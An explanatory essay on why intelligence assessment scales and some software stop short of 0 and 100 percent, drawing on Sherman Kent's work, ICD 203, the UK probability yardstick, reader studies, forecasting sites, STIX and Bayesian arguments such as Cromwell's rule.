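# Why intelligence tools stop short of 0 and 100 percent certainty

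## What do the probabilities in an intelligence assessment mean?

An intelligence assessment is a reasoned judgment about what is happening or will happen, written to inform someone's decision. Analysts work from incomplete information, so they usually attach a likelihood, which is their stated probability that a claim is true or that an event will happen. They give it as a number or as a phrase such as "very likely" that stands for a range of numbers. Official scales for these phrases tend to stop just short of 0 and 100 percent. The American scale runs from 1 to 99 percent. It appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Whether leaving out 0 and 100 makes sense depends on what the numbers in between mean, and intelligence officers have argued about that since at least 1951.

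### Who writes and who decides

Decision-makers rely on intelligence services to learn what they cannot observe themselves. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making". A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, for example, so the service recruits a source who has access to them. In Britain, according to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), the agencies collect material, assessment bodies such as the Joint Intelligence Organisation weigh it against everything else the government holds on the subject, and the finished product goes to ministers and senior officials. They may then authorise military activity or a diplomatic response based on it.

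The people who write an intelligence assessment do not decide what to do about it. That separation owes much to Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who joined wartime intelligence in 1941, worked at the CIA from 1950 to 1967, and came to run its Office of National Estimates. Davis (1992), in *Analysis and Policy*, summarizes Kent's advice as giving analysts institutional independence so that they stay objective, and having them seek guidance from policymakers so that their work stays relevant. The concern is that an analyst who wants a particular policy, or who answers to someone who wants it, will be tempted to shade the estimate. ODNI's standards therefore forbid analysts to let a policy preference influence their judgments. The separation also has a drawback, and fp21, a foreign-policy think tank, points to decades of reviews that urged analysts and policymakers to work together more closely.

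An assessment needs a probability because analysts judge how likely an event is, while decision-makers choose how to respond. Suppose analysts put the chance of a border attack at 20 percent. The decision-maker then has to weigh the harm an unopposed attack could do against the drawbacks of moving a division. If the analysts rounded the 20 percent down to "no attack," they would be making that decision themselves without telling anyone.

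Software now produces assessments too. A synthesis tool combines many reports or data sources into one assessment, often with a probability attached. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses large language models to summarise vast amounts of open-source material and lets analysts query it through a chatbot. In April 2026, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* described a report that the agency had produced with AI and no human involvement. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, stressed that humans would keep making the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

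A tool of this kind can cover far more material than any analyst could read, but it replaces a person's judgment with a calculation. Hughes and colleagues emphasise that the outputs are probabilistic, prone to error when the data are incomplete or skewed, and that it is often hard to see how the system reached them. They hold that the body producing the assessment remains responsible for evaluating the tool's accuracy and error rates. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst, argues that platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make it harder for analysts to sustain "epistemic restraint". This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it bears directly on how readily analysts will give a probability close to 100 percent.

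### Kent's airfield

*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964), an essay for the CIA's in-house journal, is still the standard account of what the qualifiers are for. It opens with an officer reporting on a photoreconnaissance flight. The officer points to the map and says that there is a new airfield at this spot, with a longest runway of 10,000 feet. The officer then says that it is "almost certainly a military airfield", and finishes by forecasting that the Blanks (Kent's stand-in for a foreign country) could easily lengthen the runways and work the field into their system of strategic bases, and that sooner or later they probably will.

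The location and the runway are as close to indisputable fact as intelligence gets. The officer adds no qualifier because the crew knew the aircraft's position precisely and the camera recorded what lay below. Even here, Kent writes of "a high degree of certainty" rather than complete certainty, presumably on purpose.

Whether the field is military also has a true answer, which the Blanks know and the officer does not. The officer's evidence is good but entirely circumstantial: the only aircraft on the field are military, many of them stand in protected bays, and the support area looks like those of known military installations. Kent reckons that this evidence makes the case about 90 percent of the way, and the officer says "almost certainly" to tell the listener that some doubt remains.

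The Blanks may not have decided whether to extend the runway, in which case no photograph or spy could settle the question. The officer has almost no evidence and reasons from the logic of the situation, so "probably" conveys a lower likelihood here than the claim about the field's purpose did. A more cautious officer could just call the extension "possible", which for Kent means only that it is neither certain nor impossible.

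Kent thought that the most important passages of intelligence writing contain far more judgments and forecasts than facts, because states guard most closely what others most want to know about them. If he was right, much of the meaning of these passages depends on their qualifiers, so it is very important that readers understand them as the writer intended.

### The "serious possibility" of 1951

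In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the most formal assessment they produce together, on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a declassified paper from the same spring, quotes the estimate's reasoning. The agencies could not determine whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. The Kremlin might expect a quick success without Western intervention, expect large-scale Western support for Yugoslavia and hold back, or accept the risk of general war. Given the satellites' military and propaganda preparations, the agencies concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

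About twenty specialists had worked on the draft containing that sentence, with written contributions from the agencies. The Board of National Estimates had presided over the text, and an interagency committee under the Director of Central Intelligence had approved it. A few days after it appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent answered that his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent, so they had approved the wording while disagreeing on whether an attack was more likely than not.

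The phrase survived anyway. On 4 May, six weeks after the original, an updated estimate used it again word for word.

Kent thought writers used such expressions partly out of carelessness, but also because the expressions seem to convey a definite meaning while absolving the writer of responsibility or distancing the estimate from anyone in particular. He advised the estimators, "Let the judgment be unmistakable and let it be unmistakably ours." The suspicion that vague doubt protects the forecaster therefore dates back to the first attempts to put numbers on that doubt.

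### The odds table

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, set out to define the words. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but realized that intelligence data could not justify such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. They then started from the numbers instead and kept five bands. The table below gives their figures and the range each margin implies.

| Chance | Margin | Implied range | Wording |
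|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none | Certainty |
| 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% | Almost certain |
| 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% | Probable |
| 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% | Chances about even |
| 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% | Probably not |
| 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% | Almost certainly not |
| 0% | none | none | Impossibility |

The bands have gaps between them (nothing covers 15 percent, for example), which Kent would not have minded much, but the top and bottom of the chart matter more here. Certainty and impossibility are its boundaries, and Kent labelled everything between them "the general area of possibility". Odds belong only inside that area. "Almost certain" goes no higher than 99 percent, and Kent warned readers that an estimate calling it almost certain that Castro would not try to shoot down a U-2 spy plane still left an appreciable chance, say 5 percent or less,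 that he would.

Kent's estimators routinely expressed certainty by leaving out the odds. They were certain that Stalin was in charge of the Soviet Union, so they stated it as fact or took it for granted. They were equally sure that Yugoslavia would not break off along its borders and disappear, so they did not mention it.

Readers seem to have understood the convention. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion piece to Kent's essay, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers on what such words meant to them. For "will", the most common answer in both groups was 100 percent, and 91 percent of each group came within 10 points of it. For "almost certainly", 99 percent of the analysts came within 10 points of 90. "Serious possibility" was still too vague to be useful, with a significant range from 25 to 95 percent. These results suggest that people agree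 most on words near the ends of the scale, although "undoubtedly" most often meant 100 percent to analysts and 90 percent to policy officers.

Some of Kent's colleagues objected to giving expressions of probability fixed meanings. Davis (2002), in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*, recounts that a deputy, R. Jack Smith, complained that Kent was turning them into "the biggest bookie shop in town", and that Kent replied he would rather be a bookie than a poet. Kent called his opponents "poets", but he conceded one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer conveys it. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Numerical estimates were also rare. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, examined 379 declassified NIEs from 1964 to 1994 and found only 16 that discussed probability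 in quantitative terms, even counting phrases like "close to even".

### How one event can have a probability

For a coin, "fifty percent" describes a long-run frequency, meaning that about half of a thousand tosses come up heads. But there is only one airfield, and 1951 happened only once, so it is not obvious what 90 percent or 65 percent could describe.

The probabilities in an intelligence assessment describe a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the person making a claim thinks the evidence supports it. An officer who is 90 percent sure that the field is military should think it fair to stake nine dollars to win one. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that the question of where Osama bin Laden was hiding had a correct answer throughout the ten-year search, yet uncertainty remained until President Obama authorised the raid. Bin Laden was either in the compound or not, so in one sense the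 probability was already 0 or 100 percent, but that was no use to Obama because nobody knew which. A likelihood of, say, 60 percent describes what the analysts know, so it can be sensible even when the matter is already settled. Two analysts with different evidence can therefore state different likelihoods without either having made a mistake.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Analytic confidence is rated separately from likelihood and describes how sound and stable the basis for a likelihood estimate is. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate it with Syria in the spring of 2012. Analysts with extensive, good and conflicting evidence might have high confidence in their estimate that President Assad had a 50 percent chance of losing power within the year, since one more report would hardly change it. Analysts with very little information might also say 50 percent, but with low confidence,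 since the next report could change their minds. A decision-maker who has time to wait would treat those two estimates quite differently.

In practice, analysts conflate likelihood and confidence. The 2007 NIE on Iran's nuclear programme defined both, but by Friedman and Zeckhauser's count, its key judgments used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable something was. It never gave both ratings for the same prediction. The verbal scale did not help much either. When the NIE called Iran "unlikely" to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013, that could have meant a 10 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, based on speculation or on reliable information. ODNI now bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to a 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University (NIU), this rule has not solved the problem, and Kent's essay does not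 discuss confidence at all.

In the NIU paper's examples, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is plausible with moderate confidence, but "almost certainly" with low confidence is nonsensical. The two ratings are separate, but if low confidence means that the estimate could easily move, it conflicts with near certainty. Consistent analysts cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average, because if they did, they should change it now. At 97 percent, their doubt is 3 percent, and it must still average 3 percent across all the reports that might arrive next. It can therefore rise to 50 percent or more in at most 3 out of 50 cases, or 6 percent. At an even chance, no such limit applies, and the next report could settle the matter either way.

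An analyst who states a probability of 97 percent is therefore already claiming that the estimate is fairly stable. This conclusion is weaker where an agency rates confidence by the quality of its sources, because analysts can be nearly certain of some things without any intelligence sources, such as that Yugoslavia would remain in the same location.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If officers call twenty airfields military, each at 90 percent, about eighteen should turn out to be military. If only fourteen do, the officers were overconfident, and if all twenty do, they may have been underconfident, though a proper check needs more than twenty cases. Calibration can be tested only across a collection of judgments, and this test gives private degrees of belief a meaning that other people can check.

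A track record matters even more for a synthesis tool, because it is a stretch to credit software with a degree of belief. For a decision-maker, the tool's "90 percent" means however often its past judgments at 90 percent have proved correct. Without such a record, it is unclear whether the figure means anything. The Cipher Brief lists the level of confidence that should accompany machine-generated insights among the questions now becoming practical problems for analysts.

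Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a good estimate to well-calibrated odds in a horse race, where the favourite can lose without the odds having been wrong. No one invaded Yugoslavia in 1951, but an event with a 65 percent chance fails to happen about one time in three. The outcome therefore does not show that Kent's 65 percent was a mistake, or that the colleague who meant 20 percent had read the evidence better. If anyone on the Board had said 100 percent, the absence of an invasion that year would have proved them wrong.

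## Which standards and tools leave out 0 and 100 percent, and what reasons do they give?

Official scales differ on whether an analyst may assign a probability of 100 percent. The American and British scales exclude it, and NATO's leaves the question open. A Canadian intelligence unit allowed it, and the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) allows it too. The table shows the two ends of each scale.

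| Scale | Lowest step | Highest step | Room for 0 and 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (2015) | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Almost certain, 95–99% | No |
| UK (2025) | Remote chance, above 0 to about 5% | Almost certain, about 95 to below 100% | No |
| NATO (2016) | Highly unlikely, less than 10% | Highly likely, more than 90% | Not stated |
| Canadian unit (2004–2011) | 0/10 | 10/10 | Yes |
| UN climate panel | Exceptionally unlikely, below 1% | Virtually certain, above 99% | Yes |

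The American scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the analytic standards that ODNI issued in 2015. Between its end bands, the scale has "very unlikely" (5–20 percent), "unlikely" (20–45), "roughly even chance" (45–55), "likely" (55–80) and "very likely" (80–95). Analysts must use these terms, or a parallel set that includes "remote" and "nearly certain", whenever they express a likelihood. ODNI has since amended the directive, but only to strengthen the office that hears complaints about analysts' objectivity and to require annual training. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still listed the version of 2 January 2015 in July 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was still directing analysts to follow the directive later that year.

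In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) publishes a "Probability Yardstick" for the government's assessment bodies. The version in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also has seven bands, with gaps between them. "Realistic possibility" runs from about 40 to just below 50 percent, and "likely" starts at about 55. An analyst who thinks the odds are exactly even therefore has no term for that, and has to lean one way or use other words and explain them.

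The British scale includes anything below 100 percent, such as 99.9 or 99.999. The American scale runs from 1 to 99 percent, so it cannot express a one-in-a-thousand chance. If analysts put the risk of an accidental missile launch next week at one in a million, that risk would count as a "remote chance" on the British scale, but the lowest American figure, 1 percent, would overstate it by a factor of ten thousand.

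*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces NATO's scale, which has only five bands. The top band, "more than 90 percent", includes 100 percent as worded. A 1983 American estimate on the Soviet space programme used a similar scale, in which "very high" meant more than 90 percent.

*Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, includes both the Canadian and climate scales. An intelligence manager named Barnes developed the Canadian scale, and Barnes's analysts put a number from 0/10 to 10/10 beside their verbal judgments. They resisted using numbers at first, particularly percentages, because numbers might look scientifically calculated, but they got used to it. The climate panel's bands overlap. "Likely" means 66 to 100 percent, so it includes "very likely" and "virtually certain".

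Analysts can still state facts when a scale leaves out 100 percent. ODNI requires them to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and the scale applies only where they express a likelihood. An analyst can still write that a runway is 10,000 feet long without giving odds, as Kent's officer did. Similarly, the climate panel's 2010 guidance lets authors present findings with overwhelming evidence as statements of fact, and its 2021 report calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Unlike the American and British services, the panel also lets its authors express certainty, or something indistinguishable from it, as a probability.

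### The reasons on record

PHIA gives the clearest official reason. Intelligence tends to be incomplete, conflicting or unreliable, so analysts can reduce uncertainty but "cannot fully eliminate it". PHIA therefore promises always to tell customers what doubt remains in the key judgments, so they can consider it when they decide. A top band that stops below 100 percent follows from this argument, though PHIA does not explicitly apply it to the ends of the yardstick.

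PHIA asks analysts to explain their doubt as well as state it. They rate their analytic confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then write a statement identifying where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. PHIA's common standards (2025) also require judgments to be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. An assessment that something "could" happen at some point would fail this test even though it conveys doubt.

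ODNI gives no reason for stopping at 1 and 99 percent. It only describes likelihood as "a full spectrum from remote to nearly certain". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reproduces the closest thing to an American explanation, an older text box that the National Intelligence Council began printing in its national estimates around 2005. A presidential commission had just criticised analysts for failing to state the basis for their most critical judgments, including those on Iraq's supposed weapons. In the box, the Council told readers that its judgments were not facts, proof or knowledge, that "unlikely" did not mean an event would not occur, and that even a high-confidence judgment could be wrong.

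These reasons explain why a judgment should fall short of 100 percent, but not why it should stop at 99 rather than 99.9. Marchio, writing while ODNI was still drafting the scale, calls it an adaptation of Kent's table, where "almost certain" also goes no higher than 99. ODNI may have kept the limit from Kent's 1964 table, but this is an inference that ODNI does not confirm.

People outside the standards bodies give other explanations. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalls a senior manager who wanted analysts to make a call but avoid "hammer judgments" such as "leader x will win the election", which the analyst regards as a form of overconfidence. Mandel and Irwin mention a suggestion from earlier research that experts may prefer words to numbers because words are harder to check. That suggestion concerns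 vague language rather than a cap, and a stated 99 percent is much easier to check than "serious possibility". The official texts also offer no support for using the scale as protection against being wrong. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce that risk, although an instruction is not evidence of how analysts behave.

### The 1976 trial of percentages

American defence intelligence tried to quantify its uncertainty decades before ICD 203. In the early 1970s, senior readers of intelligence complained that too many conclusions came without qualification. One Pentagon official wrote in 1974 that readers were uneasy about these conclusions because they knew that nobody could answer some of their questions with high confidence. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, wanted analysts to measure their uncertainty and explain how they had done it.

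According to Marchio, the idea for a trial came from Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who had worked under Kent and ran the DIA shortly before the trial began. Under Graham, the agency had already printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. Graham and a later director, Samuel Wilson, were frustrated with the usual estimative terms and thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too.

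In January 1976, DIA analysts began putting percentages such as 30, 50 or 90 in selected notices, appraisals and estimates to show how likely a judgment was to be valid. They added a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material, in an early attempt to report likelihood and confidence separately. The DIA asked 750 readers what they thought and received 128 replies. Most of those who replied liked the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters. Many of the readers who didn't reply may have been indifferent, but in July the agency dropped the letters and started attaching percentages to every major judgment in its notices.

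The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably for another two years in some form. Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why it ended, but thinks it ended largely because its supporters left. The White House committee that had pressed for the change ceased to exist in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson left seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had already doubted that explicit uncertainties were feasible or useful. Demand was also weaker than the reformers had assumed. An April 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found that people were satisfied with "probably" and "likely", even though they admitted that these words meant different things to different readers.

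Several analysts also warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than the data, or an analyst's hunch, could support. PHIA still gives this as its reason for using words rather than numbers. Don Mathis, who wrote DIA notices at the time, thought percentages had not always worked well, partly because training was insufficient and nobody consistently tracked whether the judgments were accurate. His complaint seems more serious, because without a record the agency could not check its calibration. Neither objection has much to do with the ends of the scale, and Marchio describes no dispute over whether analysts could write 0 or 100.

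### Do readers understand the scale?

A cap is of little use if readers attach their own numbers to the words. Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight statements from American intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words. Another saw ICD 203's numbers in brackets after the words, a third could click through to the full table, and a fourth could hover over the term to see the numbers.

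The researchers measured agreement as the overlap between a reader's range and the official one, divided by the full span of the two. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20, they share 10 points out of 19, or about 53 percent. Average agreement was 32 percent with words alone, 39 percent with the table, 40 percent with the hover text, and 66 percent with the numbers in the text. One reason for the table's low figure is that fewer than half of the people offered it opened it.

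The 66 percent is an average overlap, so it does not mean that a third of readers misunderstood. Mandel and Irwin point out that readers score lower on this measure if they give a narrow range inside the official one. A simpler test, which also favoured putting numbers in the text, checked whether the reader's best estimate fell inside the official band. It did 82 percent of the time with numbers and 59 percent without. Earlier experiments with the climate panel's scale found much lower agreement, even with numbers in the text, perhaps partly because the scale's bands overlap.

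The statements in the main experiment used only the four terms from "very unlikely" to "very likely", leaving out the end bands where the cap and floor lie. In a separate exercise that included the end bands, Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what the terms meant outside the context of a report. People gave "almost certainly" a lower probability than ICD 203 does, and "almost no chance" a higher one. Readers therefore seem to add their own doubt to the doubt an analyst has already expressed by avoiding 0 or 100 percent, and may take the judgment as less certain than the analyst meant.

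Putting the numbers in the text is a simple remedy, and the words may not be needed at all. Mandel and Irwin gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a forecast about the survival of displaced civilians, using NATO's bands. Readers who saw only a numerical range matched the standard as closely as those who saw both the words and the range, and both groups did better than those who saw only words. This result counts against PHIA's preference for words. PHIA's worry about false precision could still be right, because these experiments tested whether readers recovered the intended number, not whether they trusted it too much.

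### Proposals to redraw the American scale

The former analyst in The Cipher Brief wants to replace ICD 203's seven bands with four, arguing that the current scale forces analysts to make overly fine distinctions by judging human behaviour to within five percentage points. That is roughly true of the end bands, which cover 1–5 and 95–99 percent, but the others are between 10 and 25 points wide. The objection therefore applies mainly to judgments close to certainty, where going from 95 to 99 percent cuts the chance of being wrong from 5 percent to 1 percent.

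The same analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments and estimates that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts just write "likely" or "unlikely", and much of the best work reaches customers by email or phone. This is one person's recollection, and "likely" is itself an ICD 203 term, so these analysts may have been using the scale's words without thinking about its numbers. But if the recollection is typical, the 99 percent limit applies to less of what decision-makers hear than its official status suggests.

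*Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments* (Levin, 2025) keeps the existing terms for readers but proposes a different scale for analysts to use among themselves. Levin takes "probably" to describe how certain the analyst is, so the new scale would run from 50 percent, where the analyst cannot judge either way, to 99 percent. An analyst who would now give an attack a 6 to 20 percent chance would instead report being 80 to 94 percent certain that the adversary will do something else.

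The arithmetic is the same as before, but the rewording makes it harder to overlook that a low probability is a strong claim. Levin wants analysts to support that claim with evidence or reasoning, and holds that a lack of reports about an attack does not justify any certainty that there will be none. This goes too far in some cases. If an attack would require weeks of visible preparation and satellites are covering the right places, seeing nothing is good evidence that no attack is coming. Neither reformer argues for letting analysts give 100 percent, and Levin explicitly excludes it, arguing that absolute certainty is impossible in intelligence analysis.

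### What the software allows

The clearest limit in software comes from forecasting websites rather than intelligence tools. On Metaculus, where members of the public forecast events and are scored for accuracy, users can enter only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 percent on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* links this limit to the site's logarithmic scoring, which would otherwise give an infinitely bad score to someone who gave 0 percent to an event that then happened. With the limit, scores on one of the site's main measures range from −897 at worst to +99.9 at best. The stated reason for the limit is to keep scores finite, and it applies whether or not anyone can be certain.

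Good Judgment Open, a similar site, uses the Brier score, which stays finite whatever the forecast. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) mentions no limit on the probabilities users may enter. It gives 0 as the best possible score and 2 as the worst. On a yes-or-no question, only forecasts of 0 or 100 percent can produce those scores, so the site presumably accepts them.

Software that exchanges intelligence often allows the full range. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a common format for sharing cyberattack information between organisations' systems. A 2017 proposal on the drafters' mailing list at OASIS included an optional confidence field that takes any whole number from 0 to 100. The wide range was not based on a view about whether a report could be certain; Jason Keirstead, a participant in the list's discussions (OASIS, 2016), explained that it was there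 "simply to accommodate more possible scales".

The current text from OASIS Open (2025) includes a table for converting ICD 203's terms into numbers and back. "Almost certain" becomes 95, and any number from 90 to 100 becomes "almost certain". The conversion therefore allows the 100 percent that ODNI left out. It also changes the term's meaning, since 92 is "almost certain" in STIX but only "very likely" under ICD 203. The 2017 proposal defined the field as the producer's confidence that the data are correct, so filling it from a likelihood scale mixes confidence with likelihood, which ODNI tries to keep separate.

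Limits can also appear by accident. EclecticIQ's platform collects and exports threat reports in the STIX format. According to EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Observed Data SDO*, the platform converts any incoming confidence value from 70 to 100 into "High" and exports "High" as 85, so a report that arrives with a value of 100 leaves with 85. Zero passes through unchanged. The upper limit comes from a coarse conversion table, though someone looking only at the exported data might conclude that the makers distrust near-certain claims.

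With AI tools, the scale may come from the user's instructions. *R0052/2026-03-31/C001* (Moore, 2026) shows the output of a personal project that uses a written prompt to make an AI system check claims and rate them in ICD 203's terms. One claim was that ICD 203 contains nine tradecraft standards, which anyone can confirm by counting. The system rated it "Almost certain (95-99%)", whereas a human analyst would have written that there are nine. The scale is meant for judgments, but any tool that must give every claim a probability below 100 percent would also cast doubt on plain facts. One hobby project is too little evidence to establish how common this problem is.

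The synthesis tools that intelligence services use are only assumed to leave out 0 and 100 percent. No maker of such a tool appears to have published a cap or floor, and public accounts of the CIA's OSIRIS do not describe which probabilities it is allowed to give. ICD 203 covers all of the agencies' analytic products, so a report written by software should presumably use the same scale as one written by a person. However, ODNI addresses its rules to analysts and the heads of agencies and does not mention software. There is no public information on whether the agencies build the 1 and 99 percent limits into their tools, put them in the prompt, or rely on a human editor to apply them.

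## Why do probability theory and scoring rules warn against 0 and 1?

Statisticians and philosophers have several reasons for avoiding 0 and 100 percent, which may differ from ODNI's reasons for leaving them out. Their reasons concern how people and software learn from evidence, hidden mistakes in reasoning, and how forecasters score predictions. Mathematicians usually write probabilities as fractions, so 100 percent becomes 1.

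### No evidence can move a 0 or a 1

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 90 percent means odds of 9:1, and 1 percent means odds of 1:99. To take account of new evidence, an analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

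new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose analysts see a 1 percent chance that a country is building a hidden missile site. They then receive a report that is 100 times more likely if the site exists than if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 100:99, a probability of just over 50 percent. If the analysts had started at 0.01 percent, the same report would have raised their estimate only to about 1 percent. If they had started at 0, they would still be at 0, because 100 times zero is zero. The table continues the example with more reports of the same strength, assuming that they are independent and do not just repeat one another.

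| Starting probability | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Analysts who gave the site a one-in-a-million chance would reach an even chance after three reports, while those who gave it a probability of 0 would stay at 0 however many reports arrived. The same is true of 1, because giving a claim a probability of 1 means giving its opposite a probability of 0.

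Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 takes an analyst from 50 percent to about 91. A second piece of the same strength leads to 99, and a third to 99.9. Each step is smaller in percentage points but requires equally strong evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, points out in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) that reaching 1 would therefore take infinitely strong evidence.

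Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, thought it unreasonable to hold a belief that no evidence could change. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), he proposed that when a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should get a probability of 0. He called this Cromwell's rule. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* traces the name to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell asked the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

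Cromwell's rule is an addition to probability theory, since the usual axioms allow a probability of 0. The rule makes an exception for statements that logic can prove true or false. For example, most people would give a probability of 0.1 to the millionth digit of π being 7, but someone who has calculated the digit accurately may assign 0 or 1.

A model can give a hypothesis zero probability even when it gives no outcome zero probability. Lindley imagines a scientist who watches a string of ones and zeros and assumes that each is the result of a fair coin toss. After 100 zeros in a row, this scientist still gives the next 1 a probability of 50 percent. The scientist treated every sequence as possible but gave zero probability to the coin being biased, so no run of results can raise that probability. If the scientist had begun by treating every degree of bias as equally likely, the chance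 of a 1 would have fallen to 1 in 102. Even that wider model fails if the digits strictly alternate, because it gives the next digit about even odds despite the obvious pattern. Lindley advises working with a simple model but being ready to abandon it when the data look surprising.

A synthesis tool can have the same defect. If its designers assumed that all its reports were independent, its model may leave out the possibility that forty of them came from one fabricator. Limiting its output to 99 percent would not reveal the error. Asking the tool how reliable it is would not reveal it either, so a proper check has to come from someone outside the model. Lindley cites a proof by the statistician Philip Dawid that anyone who follows Bayes' rule is certain, by their own probabilities, of being well calibrated over the long run. The scientist with the fair-coin model would be certain of this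 too, since that model makes 100 zeros in a row almost impossible.

A probability of 0 can also prevent evidence from settling a disagreement. If one analyst gives the missile site a 5 percent chance and another gives it 60, enough good evidence will bring their estimates together. But if the first analyst says 0, no evidence can change that estimate, which Lindley considers a refusal to let experiments decide.

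All of this applies to the probability an analyst or tool works with, which may differ from the one it reports. An analyst who writes "100 percent" can still reconsider when a new report comes in, but software that stores a 1 and applies Bayes' rule can't revise it. Software that stores 99.9999 percent and displays 100 still updates normally, so the rounding does harm only if another person or tool relies on the displayed figure. That could easily happen when systems exchange assessments automatically, for example in the STIX format. A second tool that took the displayed 100 percent as its starting probability would be unable to revise it using Bayes' rule.

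### The reasoning may contain a mistake

An analyst or a tool usually derives a probability from an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this for estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument about it is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

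When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument looks solid but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance if the argument is flawed. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The same formula lowers very high probabilities. Say that a synthesis tool gives an event a probability of 99.99 percent, but there is a 2 percent chance that the tool is faulty. A faulty tool can still be right by luck, so the decision-maker also needs a probability for the event without the tool's help. If that is 60 percent, the calculation is:

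0.9999 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.02 ≈ 0.992

The overall probability is 99.2 percent. The chance that the event does not happen has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 120, and nearly all of that chance comes from the possible fault. If the tool had given 100 percent, the overall probability would still have been 99.2 percent. The extra nines are of almost no use to the decision-maker until someone has shown that the tool fails much less often than 2 percent of the time.

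The correction is trivial in the middle of the scale. If the same tool had given an estimate of 70 percent, the overall figure would be 69.8 percent. So although the possibility of faulty reasoning affects every estimate, it is a particular problem for near-certain judgments.

To judge whether a 2 percent fault rate is realistic, it helps to look at the evidence Ord and colleagues collected on how often careful people make mistakes. Under one statistical model of biomedical publishing, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These rates don't describe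 intelligence software, and many of the errors were probably harmless, but the rates make a one-in-a-million fault rate hard to believe without strong evidence.

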